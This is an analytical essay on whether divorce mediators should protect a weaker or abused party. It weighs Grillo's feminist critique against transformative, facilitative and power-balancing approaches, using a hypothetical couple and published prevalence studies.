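# Power Imbalance, Domestic Abuse and Mediators Who Decline to Protect the Weaker Party

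## Mediation, party choice and domestic abuse

In mediation, a third party with no power to decide helps people in a dispute talk and, if they wish, agree. Separating parents often use it to settle where the children will live and how to divide money and property. Some mediators are non-directive, meaning they do not steer the discussion or the outcome, even when one party seems to be losing out. Feminist and family-law critics, notably the legal scholar Trina Grillo, object that this restraint lets a dominant or abusive partner prevail. Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger, who founded the best-known non-directive school, answer that a mediator who protects the weaker party takes over that party's decisions. Designers of AI systems that people consult about their disputes must now also choose whether those systems should protect the weaker party.

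In a hypothetical case, Claire and Martin are divorcing and have two children. Martin wants the children on school nights. Claire says at first that the children sleep better at her house, then that he could have Wednesdays, then that he can have the whole week. When he proposes to keep his pension and leave her the car, she says "That's fine" before the mediator has finished asking about it. After an hour she has given way on five points and he on none.

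A judge at a contested hearing would take evidence about the children and the assets and then impose an order on both parents. Claire's reluctance to press her case might still hurt her, but the judge would decide.

A facilitative mediator manages the process and looks for an agreement that meets both sides' needs. The mediator would draw up an agenda, ask why school nights matter to each parent, and suggest other schedules. When Claire quickly says "that's fine", the mediator might ask whether the plan really works for her, or ask to see the pension statement.

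A transformative mediator, the kind Bush and Folger train, would let the parents set the agenda. When Claire concedes, the mediator might repeat both things she has said, that the children sleep better with her and that Martin can have the week, and ask what she wants to do. If she thinks it over and still gives up the week, the mediator would accept her decision.

### Self-determination, impartiality and empowerment

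All mediators claim to respect the parties' choices. The general American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution. It defines self-determination as a "voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". These choices cover the process as well as the outcome, so a party may leave. The code also states that a mediator "cannot personally ensure" that anyone's choice was free and informed. Both camps can therefore appeal to self-determination, with one arguing that Claire is choosing freely and that overriding her would violate it, and the other that she has no free choice for the mediator to respect.

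That code defines impartiality as freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) add a commitment to assist all participants rather than any one of them. Coaching Claire toward better terms is hard to reconcile with that commitment, but a mediator who watches her give everything away can behave consistently with it even when the result heavily favors Martin.

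Transformative mediation rests on two further terms, empowerment and recognition. Bush and Folger (2010) argue in *Transformative Mediation* that conflict leaves people confused, indecisive and unsure of themselves, and also makes them suspicious and closed to the other person. Each condition worsens the other, so the interaction deteriorates. Empowerment, which readers easily misunderstand, is a party's movement out of the first condition, toward clarity and the ability to decide. Recognition is movement out of the second, toward understanding and responding to the other party. Bush and Folger say empowerment usually comes first, because people who still feel vulnerable rarely make that effort for an opponent.

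None of this involves equalizing power. Bush and Folger hold that almost everyone in a conflict feels weakened, whatever their "power position" at the start. Martin, with his pension and his confident manner, can need empowerment as much as Claire does, and the mediator offers it to both. Both could leave the session clearer and calmer without any change in the power gap between them. Claire's empowerment might even consist in deciding, with a clear head, to accept the terms she had been mumbling agreement to. Strengthening the weaker party or restraining the stronger one is a different activity, power-balancing. Bush and Folger assign guarding parties against domination to another school, which they call "activist" mediation.

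### Voluntary and court-ordered mediation

Parties choose to attend voluntary mediation, but a judge or statute can also require them to mediate. According to Dunnigan's *Restoring Power to the Powerless*, California became the first American state to mandate mediation of custody and visitation disputes in 1981, as divorce rates and court workloads rose. The National Institute of Justice's *Mandatory Divorce Custody Mediation and Intimate Partner Violence* (2018) notes that a number of jurisdictions now require mediation in some kinds of divorce case, and reports concern that it may be neither voluntary nor fair where there has been violence.

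Parties ordered to attend mediation do not have to reach an agreement. They keep what this literature calls a right of exit, the freedom to leave mediation or refuse an agreement, though the order limits their freedom to leave. Refusing an agreement can also have consequences. The Judicial Council of California's *2025 Child Custody Mediation Outcomes Study Quick Facts* (2025) distinguishes two main models. In confidential mediation, the parents' agreement goes to the court. In "child custody recommending counseling", which made up 60% of the sessions studied, a mediator whose clients fail to agree writes a report recommending an outcome to the judge. A parent in Claire's position who refuses Martin's terms under the second model has to consider what the mediator will write about the case.

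Mandatory mediation is also hard to reconcile with a theory built on party choice. Bush and Folger accept that private benefits cannot justify it, since people can judge those for themselves. In their view, only public benefits can, and these include the civic value of citizens learning to decide for themselves and to consider each other.

### Kinds of power imbalance

The scene does not explain why Claire keeps conceding. She may have no income and be unable to afford a long dispute. She may not know what a pension is worth. Martin may have a lawyer when she has none. She may also be bad at arguing with him, or afraid of him.

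Some power imbalances are common among mediating parents. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *Snapshot Study 2008* (2010) surveyed 3,171 people from 1,739 families in California custody mediation. It found that 31% of mothers had no job, compared with 17% of fathers. At least one parent lacked a lawyer in 75% of the families and both lacked one in 42%, so in roughly a third only one parent had a lawyer. About one in ten clients who answered the exit survey said they would have benefited from help in a language other than English.

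A mediator can help with most of this without making decisions for the parties. Claire can get the pension valued, or adjourn until she has seen a lawyer. If only one party has a lawyer present, the 2025 family standards permit the mediator to pause, bring in a support person or end the mediation. Low confidence is harder to remedy, but it is close to what Bush and Folger mean by weakness, and a patient conversation may well help. The National Judicial Education Program's course page *Mediation*, drawing on a 1995 survey of mediation programs, reports that mediators generally believe specially trained mediators can manage power imbalances with special procedures, such as meeting the parties separately and watching for lopsided agreements.

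Fear is different because the pressure comes from outside the session. According to the same page, a victim of abuse may give in to the abuser's demands for fear of retaliation. If Claire expects Martin to punish her at the next handover of the children, a pension valuation won't help her, since she already knows what she is giving up and has decided that keeping it is too dangerous. Separate rooms may make the session easier, but they don't protect her after she leaves. The mediator may also miss the fear, because a frightened parent's "that's fine" can sound just like a contented one's, and the person best placed to correct the mediator has a reason to keep quiet.

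Many parents come to mediation with some fear. In the 2008 California survey, 19% of mothers and 11% of fathers were "very concerned" about future violence with the other parent. Staff who decide which couples may mediate face to face seem to give fear special weight. Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation*, studied such decisions at a court program in Washington, D.C. Of four warning signs (violence, injury, weapons and fear), reported fear best explained when the program officer advised against joint sessions. This finding describes an experienced officer's concerns and doesn't establish whether the officer was right. The kind of fear also matters, because a parent may be afraid of losing the children or appearing before a judge rather than of being assaulted.

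These causes also overlap. Claire may know nothing about the pension because Martin has hidden the statements for ten years, and she may be out of work because he made her leave her job. The 2025 family standards treat deliberately using money to deprive a partner of security as a form of domestic abuse, alongside physical, sexual and psychological abuse and coercive control.

### Isolated violence and coercive control

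Coercive control is a pattern of domination through threats, surveillance, isolation and rules, with or without physical violence. It differs from other abuse in its effect on the victim's will. *Report from the Wingspread Conference on Domestic Violence and Family Courts* (Ver Steegh and Dalton, 2008), an account of a 2007 meeting of 37 practitioners and researchers, illustrates the distinction with three cases in which one partner slaps the other. In the first, nothing like it has happened before. In the second, there has been no earlier violence, but the partner who slaps has undermined the other's attempts to find work and cut her off from family and friends. In the third, he broke her nose the week before and is threatening to kill her. A record that listed only physical acts would show the first two couples as identical.

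The conference discussed several patterns of violence: that used to maintain coercive control, that used by a victim to resist it, that which erupts from a particular quarrel, that which first occurs at separation in someone with no history of controlling behavior, and that driven by severe mental illness. The distinction matters in mediation because it bears on whether each parent can negotiate freely. Two parents who once fought physically over money may both still be able to refuse each other's proposals. But a parent who has lived for years under the other's rules has learned the consequences of refusing, and a look from the other parent during a session may be enough to remind them.

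The participants were rightly wary of using the patterns as labels. A first assault at separation can be a one-off reaction to the break-up, or it can be the first physical violence in a relationship one partner has controlled all along, brought on by that partner's loss of control. A mediator who picks the wrong label may send a victim into a joint session. Legislators have meanwhile been widening their definitions of domestic violence. *Coercive Control Is Now Domestic Violence in Arizona* (Edwards, 2026) describes a law, in force since June 2026, that counts coercive control as domestic violence in that state's parenting cases.

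### How common abuse is among mediating parents

Published estimates of the share of mediation cases involving partner violence or abuse range from 33% to 98%, according to *Does Level of Intimate Partner Violence and Abuse Predict the Content of Family Mediation Agreements?* This range is too wide to be useful unless one knows what each study asked.

*Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011) presents two often-cited results together. Newmark, Harrell and Salem (1995) asked about physical violence by the other party. *Mediator Assessment, Documentation, and Disposition of Child Custody* (Beck and colleagues, 2010) also counted emotional abuse and coercive control, and found that only 10% of cases involved no abuse by either party. An earlier study from the same group, *Analysis of Mediation Agreements* (Beck, Walsh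 and Weston, 2009), reported separate figures for each kind of abuse among 864 couples ordered to mediate. California's figures come from the 2008 survey and an earlier survey of 2,500 cases, reported in the Judicial Council of California's *Domestic Violence in Court-Based Child Custody Mediation Cases in California* (2002).

| Study | What the figure counts | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
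| Newmark and colleagues (1995), in Ballard and colleagues | Physical violence by the other party | 68% | 55% |
| Beck and colleagues (2010) | Abuse, including emotional abuse and coercive control | 85% | 77% |
| Beck, Walsh and Weston (2009) | Psychological abuse | 98% | 97% |
| Beck, Walsh and Weston (2009) | Physical abuse | 58% | 54% |
| Beck, Walsh and Weston (2009) | Sexual intimidation, coercion and rape | 56% | 29% |
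| Rossi and colleagues | Physical violence, from a list of specific acts | 59% | 51% |
| Rossi and colleagues | "Violence in your relationship", one question | 52% | 25% |
| Judicial Council of California, 1999 survey | Pushing, slapping, hitting and similar acts | 60% | 43% |
| Judicial Council of California, 1999 survey | "Physical violence" | 51% | 28% |
| Administrative Office of the Courts, 2008 survey | "Physical violence" | 48% | 27% |

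Rossi and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on wording, because they randomly assigned 741 parties at one court to one of two interviews. One interview asked about specific acts such as kicking and choking, and the other asked whether there had been violence in the relationship. Asking about specific acts slightly raised the share of women reporting violence and doubled the share of men. California's 1999 survey put both kinds of question to the same people and found a smaller increase for men, from 28% to 43%, and again a modest one for women. The studies agree fairly well when the wording matches. About half of women and a quarter of men report violence when asked a broad question, compared with around 60% of women and somewhat fewer men when asked about a list of acts. The most likely explanation is that many people, especially men, do not think of being pushed or slapped as "violence".

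Men and women report violent acts at similar rates, but this does not mean that they are in equal danger. The California questions cover violence by either parent, and half of the fathers who reported acts such as pushing or hitting said they had taken part themselves, compared with 28% of the mothers. In Washington, 48% of women and 32% of men reported fear when asked the specific questions, though more men than women said their partner had used a weapon or something like one (18% against 9%). Ver Steegh and Dalton report one way to reconcile the conflicting findings in the wider research. The sociologist Michael Johnson concluded that police and crime data mostly capture coercive control, which men commit far more often, while general surveys mostly capture quarrels that turn violent, which either sex may start.

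The highest figures need the most careful interpretation. The specific interview in Washington found coercive control in 85% of parties and some form of violence or abuse in 94%. It is hard to believe that 85% of separating parents live under the kind of domination the Wingspread group described, and the figure more plausibly includes people who reported a few controlling acts. Psychological abuse is defined even more broadly. The questionnaire that Ballard and colleagues used includes "was mean or rude to me" among its items for emotional abuse, and few divorces would be free of that. Figures above 90% show that almost no couple reaches mediation without some mistreatment, but they don't measure how many parties are too frightened to refuse a proposal.

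The newest figures look much lower because they count allegations and judges' findings rather than parents' private answers to a survey. California's 2025 study covered 1,224 sessions between parents over two weeks in May. In 40% of them, someone had alleged domestic violence in court papers, at intake screening or during the mediation, and in 13% a judge had found domestic violence within the past five years. In the 1999 survey, parents answered in private, and at least one parent reported some sign of past violence in 76% of cases. Mediators said that the parents had raised the subject in only 36% of those cases.

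## The feminist argument against leaving protection to the parties

Trina Grillo, a law professor and practising mediator, objected less to mediation than to forcing people into it. In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991) she examined California, where parents who could not agree on custody or visitation had to mediate before a judge would hear them. *Grillo's rigorous path to intentional, mindful mediation* (Tokarz, 2021) describes the article as influential in those formative years, when courts across the United States were expanding their use of mediation. Supporters promised an informal setting in which both parents could speak and make their own decisions, but Grillo argued that for many women the process did the opposite.

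### Grillo's argument

Her argument starts with the fact that mediation was mandatory. A mother who distrusted the mediator still had to attend, and in counties where mediators made recommendations to the judge, she could not safely ignore the mediator's opinions.

Mediators imposed rules that were not in any statute. They wanted parents to plan for the future, so they discouraged blame, anger and long accounts of the marriage. Grillo thought each rule did its own damage. Blaming someone partly means claiming that they violated a right of yours. A woman who is not allowed to say that her husband wronged her may decide that the fault was hers, and Grillo described an acquaintance who did. Many women already find their own anger hard to accept, and a mediator who treats it as out of place confirms their fear that they are hurting their children. Leaving out the past also removes information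 needed for the decision, such as which parent has been looking after the children.

Some of these mediators worked from family systems theory, a school of therapy that explains behavior by how family members react to each other and avoids assigning fault. Grillo objected that this value-free view can make a victim of violence appear to have brought it on herself through self-defeating habits.

The rules also treated the parents as equals when often they were not. Both had to give up blame and compromise, and both began with the same claim to the children, even if one had done nearly all the caring. Grillo suspected mediators of favoring joint custody, and she was dismayed that some warned reluctant parents that a judge might prefer the "friendlier parent".

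Mediators could also keep lawyers out of the session. Grillo saw a lawyer as partly a shield for a woman, who could tell her husband to call her lawyer instead of refusing him to his face. In court, the lawyer could also express her anger for her.

Grillo's last step concerned the sense of self. She held that women tend to be more relational than men, more concerned with other people and more open to their feelings and judgments. In mediation with her former husband, such a mother absorbs his wishes and complaints while she tries to state her own. If she holds out, she feels selfish and may present every request as something the children need. If she gives way, she may lose what matters most to her. Grillo compared this forced engagement with rape, partly to make a point about consent. Many people find mediation helpful, but we can infer nothing from this about someone who was forced into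 it, just as the existence of consensual sex does not make all sex consensual.

Grillo's account of Linda and Jerry shows how these steps fit together. Jerry worked for a railroad on an unpredictable schedule that took him away about three nights a week. Linda had taken a job in a child care center so that she could keep their son Kenny with her. After the divorce Jerry saw Kenny only sporadically. A year and a half later he moved a thousand miles away and remarried, then asked for substantial time with Kenny, who was three and a half. Kenny went to him for Thanksgiving. Jerry and his new wife left Kenny during the day at an unlicensed facility that used corporal punishment, and kept him until Christmas although they had agreed to send him back after Thanksgiving.

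Linda took these concerns to mediation. The mediator was rude to her, would not listen, and decided that Kenny should spend every other month with his father. The mediator told Linda she would recommend that the court give Jerry sole custody if Linda refused.

Grillo describes at least some of her session accounts as composites. They show how mediation could harm someone, and a reader who has sat through a bad session may well recognize them, but they can't show how often mediation does so.

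### Silencing the weaker party and failing to protect her

People who cite Grillo often conflate two complaints. One is that mediators silence women by imposing norms about blame, anger and compromise. The other is that mediators stand by while a dominant husband gets his way.

Almost everything that happens to Linda in the session silences her. Jerry hardly has to press her, because the mediator does it for him. This is a complaint about directive mediators. A non-directive mediator would have no preferred schedule for Kenny, would make no threats, and would let Linda talk about Thanksgiving as long and as angrily as she liked. Bush and Folger could cite her case to support their own approach.

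Now suppose that the mediator listens to everything Linda has to say. Jerry replies that he will keep taking her back to court until her money runs out, and Linda says that he can have every other month. A non-directive mediator would check that she had considered this and then accept her concession. The complaint that the mediator stands by applies fully here, and this case is much closer to Claire's situation with Martin. Grillo's account of the relational self also explains how Linda might concede without any threat, because she can't bear to seem selfish.

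Non-directive mediators therefore have to answer the parts of Grillo's article on forced engagement and giving in. The parts on unwritten rules mostly concern other mediators' practice. But a mediator who drops the rules against blame and anger drops them for both parties, and a husband who is better at recrimination than his wife may gain more than she does.

Joshua Rosenberg, who taught alongside Grillo and had learned about mediation from her, replied at length in *In Defense of Mediation*. He complained that she put mediators in a double bind. In her account, they go wrong whether they allow anger or prevent it, and whether they correct an imbalance of power or leave it alone. He has a point, but much of the bind disappears if the complaints about anger and power are considered separately, because a mediator could avoid both suppressing a wife's anger and ignoring a husband's bullying.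 The bind over power is real, because a mediator who helps one side is no longer impartial. But that supports Grillo's conclusion. If nothing a mediator does will make the session fair to a particular woman, there is a good case for not ordering her into it.

### How power works in a divorce negotiation

While Grillo wrote mainly about what mediators do, Penelope Bryan's *Killing Us Softly* (1992) concentrated on the spouses. Bryan divided their power into tangible resources, such as income, education and occupation, and intangible ones, such as status, self-esteem and the expectation of doing well. She argued that husbands usually hold more of both. Expectations matter in bargaining because someone who expects little asks for little and settles early. On Bryan's account, mediators' talk of cooperation makes this worse by playing down the wife's legal entitlements and leaving her to bargain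 for herself against a husband who has usually prevailed.

This complicates the remedies available to Claire. With a valuation, she would know what Martin's pension is worth, but knowing this would not make her expect to receive half of it.

Rosenberg accepted part of this. He wrote that when two people negotiate, one is likely to be better at it, and that success seems to go with being strong-willed more than with being clever. But he denied that cooperative people generally lose. In an early study of negotiation among lawyers, cooperative lawyers did at least as well as competitive ones, although he conceded that the very worst negotiators were a small group of cooperative but ineffective lawyers. The study is weak evidence about divorce, however, because lawyers bargain for clients and don't go home afraid of the other side or ashamed of having asked for too much.

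Richard Delgado and colleagues had raised a related worry in *Fairness and Formality* (1985), mainly about members of racial minorities. They argued that prejudiced people restrain themselves in settings that remind them of public norms of equal treatment, and act on their prejudices more freely in private, informal ones. A courtroom has a judge, fixed procedures and a record, and mediation deliberately gives up most of this. In *Domestic Violence and Mediation* (2005), Murphy and Rubinson find the same idea in critiques made on behalf of minorities, women and poor people, which hold that formality, legal principle and official findings of wrongdoing can narrow a gap in power. They add that mediation has no appeal or public record that might expose a bad mediator.

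Rosenberg thought that Delgado's theory, which Grillo had adopted, was wrong about what releases prejudice. In his view, people express prejudice when they expect those present to accept it, which can happen in formal institutions as well as informal ones. He pointed to the slave-owning South and the Ku Klux Klan, which both valued ceremony. A judge and the local lawyers who appear every week may form a comfortable group that looks down on the parties. A biased judge can also order an outcome that a mediator could only encourage. In Alameda County, where Rosenberg had mediated, 13 of the 21 court mediators were women and six were people of color, while all the family court judges were white men.

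Both sides extrapolated here from general psychology, and Rosenberg's staffing figures cover a single county. Neither side showed that women or minority parents got better custody terms in one forum than in the other. The theory implies that non-directive mediators have fewer chances to act on their own prejudices, because they recommend nothing, but also do less to check a prejudiced or contemptuous spouse.

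### The culture of battering

All of these critics assume that the parents have a conflict and that one of them is at a disadvantage in it. Fischer, Vidmar and Ellis (1993) question that assumption in *The Culture of Battering and the Role of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases*. Because mediation exists to reduce conflict, mediators tend to treat abuse as a product of conflict. In many abusive relationships, they argue, conflict has little to do with the abuse. The abuser wants control and uses quarrels to assert it. If so, helping the couple communicate better does not address the cause.

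In this account, a culture of battering has three elements. The first is abuse, which may be emotional, physical or sexual, or may target relatives or property. The second is a systematic pattern of domination that includes the abuse. The third is a tendency on both sides to hide, deny or minimize what is happening.

The word "culture" refers to shared meanings, such as the private jokes, looks and gestures that every couple develops and outsiders miss. In an abusive couple, some of these are threats, and they work because the abuser has carried out similar threats before. One woman whom Fischer interviewed said that her partner would draw a line in the air with his finger to make her shut up. An advocate for battered women told Congress about a husband who, before a court-ordered mediation, threatened his wife with violence if she spoke against him. He said he would scratch his nose during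 the session to remind her. Ellis, an experienced mediator, once saw a man shove a pen violently across the table toward the mediators and his partner's composure change at once.

If Martin had an arrangement like this with Claire, she would say "That's fine" after a gesture that the mediator had no reason to notice. A transformative mediator who repeated her words and asked what she wanted would be asking in front of the man who had already told her what to say. A protective mediator would do little better. Coaching Claire to ask for more could put her in danger, and separate rooms would stop Martin from signalling to her but would not remove the threat. The article therefore recommends keeping such cases out of mediation altogether rather than making mediators more vigilant. This applies whether the couple are there to discuss the violence itself or only the children and the house.

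The evidence for this combines interviews with an anecdote. Fischer interviewed 83 women who were seeking court protection from their partners. Of these, 61% said that the partner had tried to control their money, 70% that he had destroyed property and 36% that he had threatened family or friends. These figures make it credible that abuse often forms a pattern wider than physical assault. But the women had already gone to court for protection, so the figures don't show how many mediating parents live this way. The story of the nose-scratching husband is an advocate's anecdote from a press report. Fischer and colleagues accept that some abuse grows out of genuine conflict, and they say that how much of it does is an empirical question.

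Their proposal is also awkward because it excludes cases in which someone has established a culture of battering, and part of what defines that culture is that both partners conceal it.

### Whether court would be better

Rosenberg defended mediation mainly by comparing it with court. He accused Grillo of judging the worst mediation against an idealized court, and said that one could condemn medicine in the same way by collecting stories of doctors who rape their patients. He argued that a mother who wants a judge to condemn her husband will usually be disappointed, because custody decisions depend on the child's best interests and not on which parent behaved better. She may speak only when a lawyer questions her. If she shows her anger, the judge can reprimand her or hold her in contempt. Unlike a mediator, the judge can also take her children away.

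He also argued that most of Grillo's horror stories came from the hybrid process, in which the mediator reports to the judge. He thought that process defensible but declined to defend it in his article. His argument is convincing in Linda's case, since the threat that broke her resistance depended on the mediator's power to recommend. But leaving out the hybrid process makes his defence narrower than it looks. Most custody mediation sessions in California still follow that model, so Grillo's complaint about coercive mediators applies widely.

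Rosenberg's numbers came from satisfaction surveys. In some areas about a third of divorcing parents would have refused mediation if they could, but when courts required it, between 75% and 80% of those parents were satisfied. About half as many were satisfied with the courts. Women were more likely than men to say that mediation had let them express their views and made them more confident about standing up for themselves. This is evidence against the claim that mediation usually silences women, and Grillo's article has no evidence on that scale. Her best data came from a single study in which women who had mediated custody scored higher on a depression questionnaire about four weeks after their disputes ended. Rosenberg replied that the study did not concern compulsory mediation, that its authors suspected the scores reflected temporary demoralization, and that nobody had replicated the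 result.

The surveys also have limits. Rosenberg took many of his figures from a report by Mary Duryee, who directed the court mediation service in Alameda County. More importantly, satisfaction is a poor measure of whether someone gave in. A mother who gave up having her children during the school week in return for a quiet month may truthfully say that she is satisfied. Grillo's point about consent applies here too, because the satisfaction of four parents out of five tells us little about the fifth, whom the argument concerns.

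Rosenberg offered two further replies to the concern that weaker parents will give in. He argued that a parent can treat any agreement as tentative, take it to a lawyer and reject it. That is sound advice for parents with lawyers, but many in mediation have none. He also argued that parents who reach compulsory mediation have already left the relationship and resisted the other's demands, so they need less protection than those who stay or who settle on whatever terms the other dictates. This is partly persuasive, but a woman can find the courage to leave and still be afraid to refuse a proposal, and the high rates of reported violence among mediating parents suggest that many have reason to be.

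His observation about private settlements is harder to answer. The spouse who prevails in mediation would probably also prevail in a negotiation without a mediator. If the parents settle privately and there is no history of physical abuse, few courts look closely at whether the terms protect them both. Noel Semple's *Mandatory Family Mediation and the Settlement Mission* (2012) makes a related criticism of the whole system. Semple argues that the feminist critique of compulsory mediation applies to the pressure to settle throughout the family courts, including pressure from judges. Most family cases settle, so a critic who compares mediation with a full trial is comparing it with something few parents ever get. Without compulsory mediation, Claire would still face pressure to compromise, from a judge at a settlement conference or from her own lawyer.

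This weakens the case for court as the remedy, but it does not clear mediation of criticism. Semple's argument does not dispute Grillo's account of how pressure affects a weaker party, and it adds to the list of people who apply that pressure. Researchers did not compare court and mediation in a randomized trial for parents with a history of violence until decades after Grillo wrote.

### Should the law exclude abused parents?

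Murphy and Rubinson sort opinion on mediating abuse cases into three positions. Some writers oppose it in every case, some would allow it with safeguards, and some would leave the choice to the victim, with proper advice about her own circumstances.

Fischer and colleagues make the strongest case for excluding abuse cases from mediation altogether. They argue that if one partner dictates what the other may say, a negotiation between them is a pretence, and that asking a woman to collaborate with her abuser may harm her further. Murphy and Rubinson largely agree, and think victims of such systematic control are unsuitable for mediation in virtually all cases. But they also warn that there is no typical victim of domestic violence. Some protect themselves and their children with great skill in very hard conditions, and may find mediation more empowering than litigation.

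Those women's partners have spent years overruling their decisions, and with a ban the state overrules another one. The ban also sends them to court, where they may have to answer hostile questions, perhaps without a lawyer. Transformative mediators take this objection much further, applying it also to protective steps inside the session.

Defenders of exclusion can answer that a victim's choice to mediate is no more trustworthy than her choice to accept bad terms. A husband who can control her in front of a mediator can also tell her to ask for mediation. This objection is serious, but the same husband can tell her to sign a private agreement, and a ban on mediation leaves him free to do so with nobody else present. Exclusion protects her only if the other route includes someone willing to examine and question the terms.

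It also matters whether the law forbids mediation or merely stops requiring it. Grillo did not object to voluntary mediation done well, but she complained that California assumed it knew better than a woman did whether mediation would be safe for her. Rosenberg replied that the state routinely overrides people's judgment, for instance by requiring motorcycle helmets, and that most divorcing people know too little about mediation to reject it sensibly. He also feared that if either parent could opt out, a husband might do so simply to force his wife through an expensive trial. That fear is reasonable, but it is an argument against a general right to opt out, not against one reserved for people with cause to be afraid. Such a right would invite false claims, as Rosenberg noticed when he considered exempting couples who were too hostile to talk, so someone would have to check the claims in private.

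By the end of his article, Rosenberg was close to this position himself. He suggested keeping mediation as the default, letting some people opt out, and having a trained screener identify people in custody cases whom it might harm. Thirty years later, Olson (2021), in *Post-Grillo*, credited Grillo's article with positive change, especially in how programs screen cases, but found that other concerns remained. Screening can keep a frightened parent away from a partner who controls her, but it would not have helped Linda much, because the mediator threatened her in that session.

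## Balancing power or supporting each party's choices

The mediator who threatened Linda had decided what was best for her son and used the court's power to get it. Mediators have long disagreed about whether they should have views on the outcome. In 1981, Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban planning who studied environmental disputes, and Joseph Stulberg, a lawyer and philosopher who wrote about mediation, debated this question in the *Vermont Law Review*. Most later arguments about protecting weaker parties draw on one or the other.

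### Whether mediators answer for the outcome

In labor disputes, people think a mediator has done well if both sides like the deal and it holds. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, thought this test too narrow for a dispute over a dam or a power station. A developer and its opponents can both be pleased with an agreement that endangers the health of people who took no part in the negotiations, or that leaves later generations to deal with the damage. Their deal can also become a precedent for others. Susskind concluded that environmental mediators should answer for the fairness of the agreements they help produce. He even endorsed mediators with "clout", meaning people publicly committed to a particular outcome and able to push the parties toward it.

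Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that such a person has no settled obligations. If a mediator decides case by case which result deserves support, the parties cannot predict what the mediator will do, and they will not use that mediator as freely as they would a neutral one. Stulberg acknowledged that people with clout, such as police officers, parents and school principals, regularly settle disputes, but he did not think this made them mediators.

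His neutral mediator took an active role, explaining the law, finding data and translating each side's demands into terms the other could hear. If an angry neighbor insists that the "young hoodlum" next door play no music between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., the mediator proposes to the youth that he may play it every day from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. The mediator was also an "agent of reality", who tells a party when its demand is out of reach and, if the party persists, makes it reconsider how much power it has. This could be hard on a weaker party, who will often hear from a candid mediator that they should settle for less.

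Neither argument fits Claire and Martin exactly. Susskind worried mainly about people who were absent from the negotiations. In a divorce those are usually the children, so his reasoning gives the mediator more reason to ask how the children will cope with the school-night plan than to win Claire half the pension. Stulberg defined mediation as non-compulsory. Nobody incurred legal liability by refusing to take part, and the mediator could not threaten an absent party with a default judgment. He relied on the parties' acceptance of the terms as the safeguard, which is weaker when a court has ordered them to attend.

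Bush and Folger report in *Mediation and Social Justice* (2012) that the profession has mostly followed Susskind, and that most facilitative mediators now accept some responsibility for fair terms. One evaluation form used in Virginia includes a question about whether the mediator helped to develop an agreement that is "balanced, fair, realistic". Stulberg held to his position, arguing in 2005 that the parties' acceptance is and should be the defining feature of justice in mediation.

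### How mediators balance power

Bush and Folger quote two authorities who recommend power-balancing. Christopher Moore, who wrote a widely used textbook, says a mediator can help the weaker party gather and analyze data, plan a negotiating strategy, find the resources to keep negotiating and make realistic concessions. The mediator might meet Claire separately, go through the pension statement with her, explain what share she could expect and help her decide which of her five concessions to take back.

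John Haynes, one of the founders of divorce mediation, went further. He thought a mediator had a responsibility to correct any imbalance that kept a couple from negotiating a fair agreement, and he sometimes did this by taking charge of how they talked. In one case, a husband goaded his wife by ignoring her and then calling her story crazy, until she exploded. Haynes held out his hand to stop her and restated her position without the "unnecessary adjectives and decibels". The husband now had to respond to what she was asking for and could no longer provoke her into losing control. Haynes described this as disempowering the husband and empowering the wife.

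Haynes was talking about bargaining power, which is different from empowerment as transformative mediators understand it. He stopped the wife from shouting, whereas a transformative mediator would have let her continue. Grillo's complaint about mediators who treat a woman's anger as out of place applies to this session, even though Haynes was acting on the wife's behalf and may well have helped her.

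Some of these techniques compromise impartiality much more than others. Asking both parents to bring their pension statements helps Claire more than Martin, but the mediator is asking the same of each. If the mediator helps Claire plan her strategy, the mediator is working for her. Objections to power-balancing usually apply more strongly to planning her strategy than to requesting documents.

Bogdanoski, in *The 'Neutral' Mediator's Perennial Dilemma*, argues that a mediator can intervene and remain neutral. He says neutrality has no fixed meaning apart from the particular parties and dispute, so a mediator may treat people unequally to keep one from exploiting the other. Power also depends on the relationship. A wealthy executive may dominate at work and still be unable to negotiate with a spouse or a child. This is a useful warning to mediators who infer power from salaries and job titles,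 since Martin's pension does not prove that he controls Claire. But a broader definition of neutrality won't reassure Martin, who will judge the mediator by his own definition. Bogdanoski also recognizes that in cases of domestic violence, mediation itself may be the problem, because an abuser can use the sessions to continue the abuse.

### Gunning's case for pursuing justice

*Mediator as Peacemaker* (Harper, 2006) describes the view of Isabelle Gunning, a law professor, that mediators should bring justice into the discussion openly. She argues that people interpret a dispute partly through cultural myths about the groups the parties belong to, and that some of these myths are demeaning. If the mediator stays neutral and leaves the myths unchallenged, they shape the result. Gunning therefore thinks the mediator should look for imbalances of power, address them and introduce the values of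 equality and justice. Mediators already introduce honesty, good faith and decorum, and she sees no reason to treat equality differently. A mediator could do this by talking about fairness in the opening statement and asking the parties to commit to a just outcome.

In *Know Justice, Know Peace* (2004), Gunning observes that people more easily connect peace with order than with justice. A quiet session in which Claire agrees to everything would be peaceful in the narrow sense of being orderly. Gunning's later article, *Justice For All In Mediation*, extends the argument to the debate about structural racism and what it requires of mediators.

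Gunning's criticism covers transformative mediators too. Harper agrees with her that they, like settlement-minded mediators, have a faith in neutrality and self-determination that perpetuates inequality when one party has much more power. He presents her as rejecting self-determination, but he also says that she wants to foster true self-determination in the disadvantaged party. On the second reading, she and Bush and Folger disagree about what people need before they can decide for themselves. Gunning thinks someone must first deal with the pressures on the weaker party, while Bush and Folger think a mediator who tries to do this adds another pressure.

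Harper admits that Gunning gives mediators little practical guidance. He suggests borrowing from narrative mediation, in which the mediator helps the parties take apart their stories about the conflict and build a more constructive one. Gunning's comparison of equality with honesty and decorum raises a deeper difficulty. Almost everyone accepts those two values, at least in public, but Claire and Martin may disagree about what equality requires. Martin may believe that a pension belongs to the person who earned it. A mediator who tells him that justice requires sharing it has decided part of the case, without the evidence a judge would have and with no possibility of appeal.

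### Bush and Folger's objections to power-balancing

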